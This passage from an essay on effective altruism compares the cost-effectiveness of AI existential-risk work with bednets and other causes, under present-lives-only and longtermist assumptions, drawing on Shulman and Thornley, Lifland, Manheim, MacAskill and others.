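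The table shows the cost of saving a present life if their guess about what $1 billion achieves is right and if it is ten times too high:

| Risk of AI catastrophe | $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | $1 billion removes 0.1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12,200 | $122,000 |
| 1% | $1,220 | $12,200 |
| 5% | $244 | $2,440 |
| 10% | $122 | $1,220 |

If the guess is right, AI safety work matches bednets once the risk reaches about 0.3%, so Nanda's 1% is enough. If the guess is ten times too high, the risk has to reach 3%. A commenter on Nanda's post makes the same point without numbers, arguing that an important problem also needs a good plan for reducing the risk, and that many people in the field believe incautious work makes things substantially worse.

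Alexander's arithmetic also depends on the size of the risk. He values a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse at 7,000 lives, which charities like GiveWell's could save for about $30 million. He thinks $30 million spent on existential risk could probably do much better than that chance. Under Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about effectiveness, that sum would lower the risk by 15 in a million if the risk is 5%, but by only 0.3 in a million if it is 0.1%.

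Eli Lifland was suspicious of the idea that the same work comes out on top whether or not future people count. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), he estimates what several kinds of work cost per life saved, or the equivalent, among those living now:

| Work | Cost per life |
|---|---|
| AI existential risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Biological existential risk | $1,000 |
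| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Bednets and similar programmes | $4,500 |

If spending $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk from AI, AI safety work is an estimated 12 times as good as bednets, but only slightly better than work on animal welfare. Lifland considers these estimates so rough that he treats options within one or two orders of magnitude of each other as roughly equal. He concludes that AI safety is a reasonable choice for someone who cares only about present people, but that making it a strong priority may require caring about future people too.

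Diminishing returns make the present-lives case weaker as the field grows. A commenter on Lifland's post, who had done the calculation for a careers newsletter, found that lowering existential risk by one percentage point saves lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities if it costs less than $234 billion. (The limit is $328 billion with 8.2 billion people and $4,000 per life saved.) The commenter thinks the first percentage point might cost $10 billion but the next might cost $100 billion or more, which would leave little advantage over GiveWell's charities. The commenter also guesses that returns are 10 to 100 times lower after the first billion dollars. If the 16-fold advantage at a 5% risk shrank by that much, AI safety would be between 1.6 times and about one-sixth as cost-effective as bednets.

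The present-lives case also depends on when the catastrophe happens. According to another comment, present people will age and die over the century, so a catastrophe in 2090 would take far fewer years of life from them than one in 2035. The case is therefore strongest for someone who expects dangerous AI soon. Even so, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post that counts the years of life lost to extinction, finds that reducing the risk looks fairly cost-effective at face value. The post adds that the benefit could be greater if some survivors live extremely long and happy lives.

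### What governments already pay to save lives

Governments routinely pay for small reductions in their citizens' risk of death. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley value reductions in the risk of events that would kill at least five billion people in the same way. They use Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next 100 years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

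Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would cut the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value these lives using the *value of a statistical life*. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to save one life in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, so the benefits are 1.6 times the costs. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the department's main figure of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are about 20 times the costs.

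About 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people alive in 2025, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even without counting benefits to future generations. Most of the money would go to reducing biological risks, though. Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance.

The evidence for the pandemic spending is also better. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is then worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. This calculation can draw on a historical record, since pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

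Even so, AI safety spending needs to reduce risk only slightly to be worth its cost. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of catastrophe this decade by 0.0015 percentage points. To do as much good as the same money spent on bednets, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.05 percentage points, over 30 times as much. The thresholds differ because the American government will pay millions of dollars to save an American life, while a donor can save a child abroad for $4,000. If we count everyone in the world, the whole $400 billion package saves lives at about $80,000 each, or $16,000 with the larger reduction in risk. Lifland raises this objection, arguing that donors should compare AI safety with the best opportunities anywhere instead of with a government's willingness to pay.

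Shulman and Thornley's chapter has forecasts from 2025 for nuclear war and pandemics, but its AI figures are older. Ord's 10% dates from 2020, when he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2120 and existential catastrophe a 20% chance if it did. In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith put the risk from advanced AI above 10% before 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020, and Shulman and Thornley put the figure at under $100 million a year.

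These numbers describe the field before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so they are poor guides to what the next dollar would achieve. A higher risk makes the work more valuable, but more spending by others makes an extra dollar less effective. If the risk were 10% instead of 5%, but an extra dollar removed only a tenth as large a share of the risk, saving a present life would cost $1,220 instead of $244. The work would still be three times as cost-effective as bednets, instead of 16 times.

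### Does every project pass?

David Manheim complains in *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* that strong longtermism makes a clear case for any measure expected to reduce existential risk even slightly. The only possible objection is then that the measure would increase the risk. If the present has substantial weight of its own, we can ask whether the reduction is worth what people today would have to give up.

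This isn't literally true of Greaves and MacAskill's argument. Asteroid detection reduces risk, but on their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives it does far less good than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill also have good reason to rank projects. If one AI project removes a thousand times as much risk per dollar as another, it does a thousand times as much good per dollar however many people will live, and a longtermist should fund it first.

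But Manheim is right that the bar can become too low to be useful. Spending $1 billion on bednets saves 250,000 lives. To match that, a project of the same cost must lower the risk of extinction by at least:

| Lives at stake | Smallest reduction that matches bednets |
|---|---|
| 8.2 billion (everyone alive today) | 1 in 33,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 in 400 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 in 4 trillion |
| 10²⁴ | 1 in 4 quintillion |

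Nobody can tell a project that lowers the risk by 1 in 4 quintillion from one that does nothing. A grantmaker who used the last row as her test would have to approve nearly every proposal that seemed slightly more likely to help than to harm. In *Against Longtermism*, Masrani warns that "by fiddling with the numbers" one can use this reasoning to cut off funding for any charitable cause. The first row is harder to manipulate because we know how many people are alive. A project that fails the first row's test may still be worth funding for the sake of the future, but its supporters have to say how many future lives they are assuming.

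Manheim's alternative is to give the far future about as much total weight as the near future, though he admits he has no strong justification for this balance. If the whole far future counted as much as everyone alive today, preventing extinction would be worth 16.4 billion lives. A $1 billion project would then be as cost-effective as bednets if it lowered the risk by 1 in 66,000. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about effectiveness, AI safety would break even at a risk of 0.15% instead of 0.3%. This view therefore doubles the strength of the present-lives case, but a project could still be too expensive to justify.

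Giving the near and far future equal weight differs from splitting a budget equally between them, a distinction that commenters on Manheim's post attribute to a talk by Ord. Suppose one project produces 10 units of far-future benefit, another produces 10 units of near-future benefit, and a third produces 8 of each. Splitting the budget between the first two yields 5 units of each kind, whereas someone who gives both periods equal weight would spend it all on the third and get 8 of each. If AI safety protects both present and future people as well as its supporters think, it resembles the third project.

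Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replies in the comments that a utilitarian calculation is very unlikely to give the present about half the weight. He doesn't object to people devoting half their effort to other things, but he thinks they should say they care about several things rather than look for a theory that makes the numbers come out equal. Yudkowsky seems right about where Manheim's figure comes from. But his reply doesn't answer Manheim's complaint about the bar, since a donor who cares about several things still has to decide when a small reduction in risk is worth the money.

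### Disputed premises and tiny odds

The argument for strong longtermism depends on claims about people who may never exist, effects that last for thousands of years, and acting on small probabilities. Alexander prefers to talk to non-philosophers about existential risk because their objections then focus on whether we are likely to die soon. Nanda similarly wants to make the case with as few claims as possible, since each extra claim is one more that a listener may reject.

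If present lives justify funding AI safety, caring about 10¹⁴ future lives as well adds a second reason without weakening the first. But advocates do harm when they offer longtermism as the only reason. A listener who rejects total utilitarianism, or doubts that we can affect the year 30,000, may then think she has also refuted the case for AI safety.

Longtermism also lets advocates appeal to much smaller probabilities. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% and a $1 billion programme removes 1% of that risk, the programme has a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. Someone who counts only present lives can't justify choosing the programme over bednets if that chance is below 1 in 33,000. If she counted 10²⁴ future lives, she could defend it at 1 in 4 quintillion. At probabilities that small, the case begins to look like Pascal's Mugging, even though the danger itself may have a 5% chance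 of occurring.

A different problem for democratic governments, according to Shulman and Thornley, is that the longtermist argument "overshoots". If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth almost any sacrifice. Governments might then pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or keep colonies of people permanently cut off from the world so that they could rebuild civilisation if it collapsed. To fund this, governments would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and the arts. Most citizens would reject such a policy, so no democracy could keep it up. Shulman and Thornley therefore think that longtermists should ask governments only for what cost-benefit analysis supports, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future.

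This is a good objection to building policy on strong longtermism alone. It doesn't apply to a government that treats extinction as much worse than the deaths it involves but doesn't give every possible future person full weight. Many voters may already hold such a view. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wipes out humanity. This rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

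It is also unclear whether longtermism is harder to promote than existential risk. Replying to Alexander, William MacAskill cites message tests in which the educated public reacted about equally well to both. In the same research, people were asked how much governments should prepare for about ten risks, and AI came last. MacAskill prefers to promote the weaker claim that protecting future generations should be *a* key moral priority, because he is more confident of it and thinks strong longtermism usually supports the same actions at current levels of spending.

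A reason's persuasiveness doesn't show whether it is the right one. Lifland thinks it would be somewhat dishonest to recruit people with short-term arguments if future lives are a large part of why the recruiter thinks the work matters. Alexander answers that his own longtermism is limited to thinking that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with billions of deaths. That view is much weaker than strong longtermism, but it goes beyond counting present lives.

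### How much more to spend

Even if present lives are enough to justify *some* AI safety work, they may justify much less of it than future lives do. To see how much less, suppose that $1 billion has already gone into the field, that the risk is 5% and that the next $1 billion would remove about 1% of it. Suppose also that the effect of an extra dollar halves each time total spending doubles. A commenter on Lifland's post considers returns of this kind, which are logarithmic, a reasonable assumption. Spending should then continue until an extra dollar does no more good than the alternative:

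| Standard | Total spending | Share of AI risk removed after the first $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Present lives, compared with bednets | $16 billion | 2.8% |
| US cost-benefit analysis, at $7 million per American life | $590 billion | 6.4% |
| 10¹⁴ future lives, compared with bednets | $200 trillion | 12% |

The last budget is more than the world produces in a year, so nobody should take it literally. Long before spending reached that level, it would displace things far more valuable than bednets. But the calculation does show how the overshoot arises, and that the choice between present and future lives can change how much to spend even when it doesn't change which cause to fund.

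The result also depends on the number of future lives. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% in every later century, the expected number of people who will live after this century is only about 40 billion. Counting them as well as present people raises the budget from $16 billion to about $96 billion. A longtermist who is pessimistic about later centuries would therefore support a much smaller budget than one who expects humanity to become safe.

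Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. They expect returns to fall steeply, because the best projects already pass the cost-benefit test and because projects reduce each other's effect. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and better monitoring would halve the second. The first measure adopted, whichever it is, would remove half a percentage point of risk, but the second would remove only a quarter of a point.

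With logarithmic returns, however, the cost-benefit policy removes only about half as much AI risk as the longtermist budget. Their claim therefore requires returns to diminish faster than logarithmically, which they argue for but don't demonstrate with data. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, reducing the risk by even another hundredth of a percentage point would save ten billion of them in expectation. Their case for stopping earlier is strongest when it rests on what a democracy can sustain and on respect for other citizens' preferences.

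### Extinction and recoverable disasters

Strong longtermism also changes how we rank catastrophes. Alexander imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for present people, but the chance of preventing war is far better if future generations count. Alexander doubts that anyone will face such a choice, because nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty.

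The choice between preventing nuclear war and making AI safe is more realistic. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. If a full-scale war would kill five billion people, removing 1% of that risk saves 2.5 million present lives in expectation. Removing 1% of a 10% risk from AI saves 8.2 million. Reducing the AI risk is then about three times as important for present people, but 100 times as important for someone who cares almost entirely about the long-term future. If removing 1% of the nuclear risk cost a tenth as much as removing 1% of the AI risk, someone who cares only about present people would choose to prevent nuclear war, while the longtermist would still choose AI safety. Shulman and Thornley add that even a war that humanity survived could leave it more vulnerable to other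 catastrophes, which makes the difference between the two risks smaller for the longtermist.

Lifland's figures nearly produce this disagreement. He says he treats nuclear and biological risk as equally tractable, but his estimate of $1,250 per life saved by nuclear work relies on a cost of $25 billion to remove 1% of the risk. His best guess for biological risk implies only $2.4 billion. At that cost, nuclear work would save a life for about $120, less than his $375 for AI, and a donor who cared only about present people would fund nuclear work first.

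Shulman and Thornley call some projects *pure longtermist goods* because they barely help present people. Their main example is a refuge whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Suppose a $1 billion refuge holds 10,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing human extinction. It saves ten present lives in expectation, at $100 million each. If humanity's recovery would lead to 10¹⁴ future lives, the refuge also saves 100 billion future lives in expectation. The benefits to present people can't justify the refuge, but they can justify spending on AI safety if the risk is high enough and the spending reduces it effectively enough.

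Governments could still pay for refuges if their citizens wanted them. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion annually. They think the proper role for longtermists in politics is to try to persuade people to care more about the future, and that the government can then spend what people are willing to contribute.

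Counting future lives can also change how fast we should develop AI. MacAskill warns that people who hear only about the near-term danger may decide that AI's benefits to them outweigh it. Suppose that safe, advanced AI would end nearly all deaths from disease and ageing. About 60 million people die each year, so if only present people count, a one-year delay is justified only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If we also count 10¹⁴ future lives, a reduction of less than one in a million would be enough. Two people who agree about the danger and would both fund safety research could therefore disagree sharply about a pause if only one of them counts future lives.

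### Values, digital minds and minimal longtermism

MacAskill's other example is a world in which we solve the technical problem of controlling AI but then use it to make bad values permanent. He thinks a large share of the future's expected value is lost this way. People alive today might do well in such a world, so the present-lives case gives little reason to prevent it. That case also gives little reason to work on how society treats digital minds. If most future minds run on computers, their treatment could matter more than anything else about the far future, but it would hardly affect anyone alive today unless such minds already exist.

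So longtermism makes the most difference to work on lasting values and digital minds, but this is also the work whose success is hardest to show in advance. Greaves and Tarsney point out that huge numbers of motivated people have tried to change values and institutions for thousands of years, often in opposite directions. Nothing guarantees that an improvement will last, whereas extinction is permanent. Greaves and Tarsney are very uncertain about the longtermist case for such work. Advanced AI could change this by giving some group the power to make its values permanent, but the case would then depend on further predictions about AI.

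In their distinction between minimal and expansive longtermism, the minimal version asks only for significantly more work on existential risks from technology. For AI, the benefit to present lives may already justify much of that work. Counting future lives mainly affects how much to spend. The amount may be modest, since a commenter on Manheim's post reports that Ord suggests a target of only 0.1% of GDP for existential risk as a whole.

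The expansive version also relies on many other ways to improve the far future, which only their far-future effects can justify. Greaves and Tarsney find two of these fairly plausible: investing money for later philanthropists and helping humanity settle space. They are less convinced by speeding up economic growth, which may only make the same progress happen sooner.

They also consider whether effects on the far future could determine everyday choices. Suppose someone gives half the money left in her bank account each month to AI safety. Buying a breakfast that costs $1 more reduces her gift by 50 cents. If AI safety does 40 times as much good per dollar as bednets, that is like taking $20 from bednets. If it does 4,000 times as much, it is like taking $2,000, which is enough to save half a life. This reasoning doesn't apply to most people, because they give nothing to AI safety.

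Greaves and Tarsney describe a broader version in which nearly everything we do slightly affects growth, education or social norms, and through them the far future. These effects are so indirect that the argument works only if the stakes are astronomical. Greaves and Tarsney note that if reducing existential risk is only 10 or 100 times as good as the best short-term alternative, ordinary considerations may still outweigh these indirect effects. So a person can think AI safety deserves far more money, even partly for the sake of future lives, without believing that the far future should determine most of her decisions.
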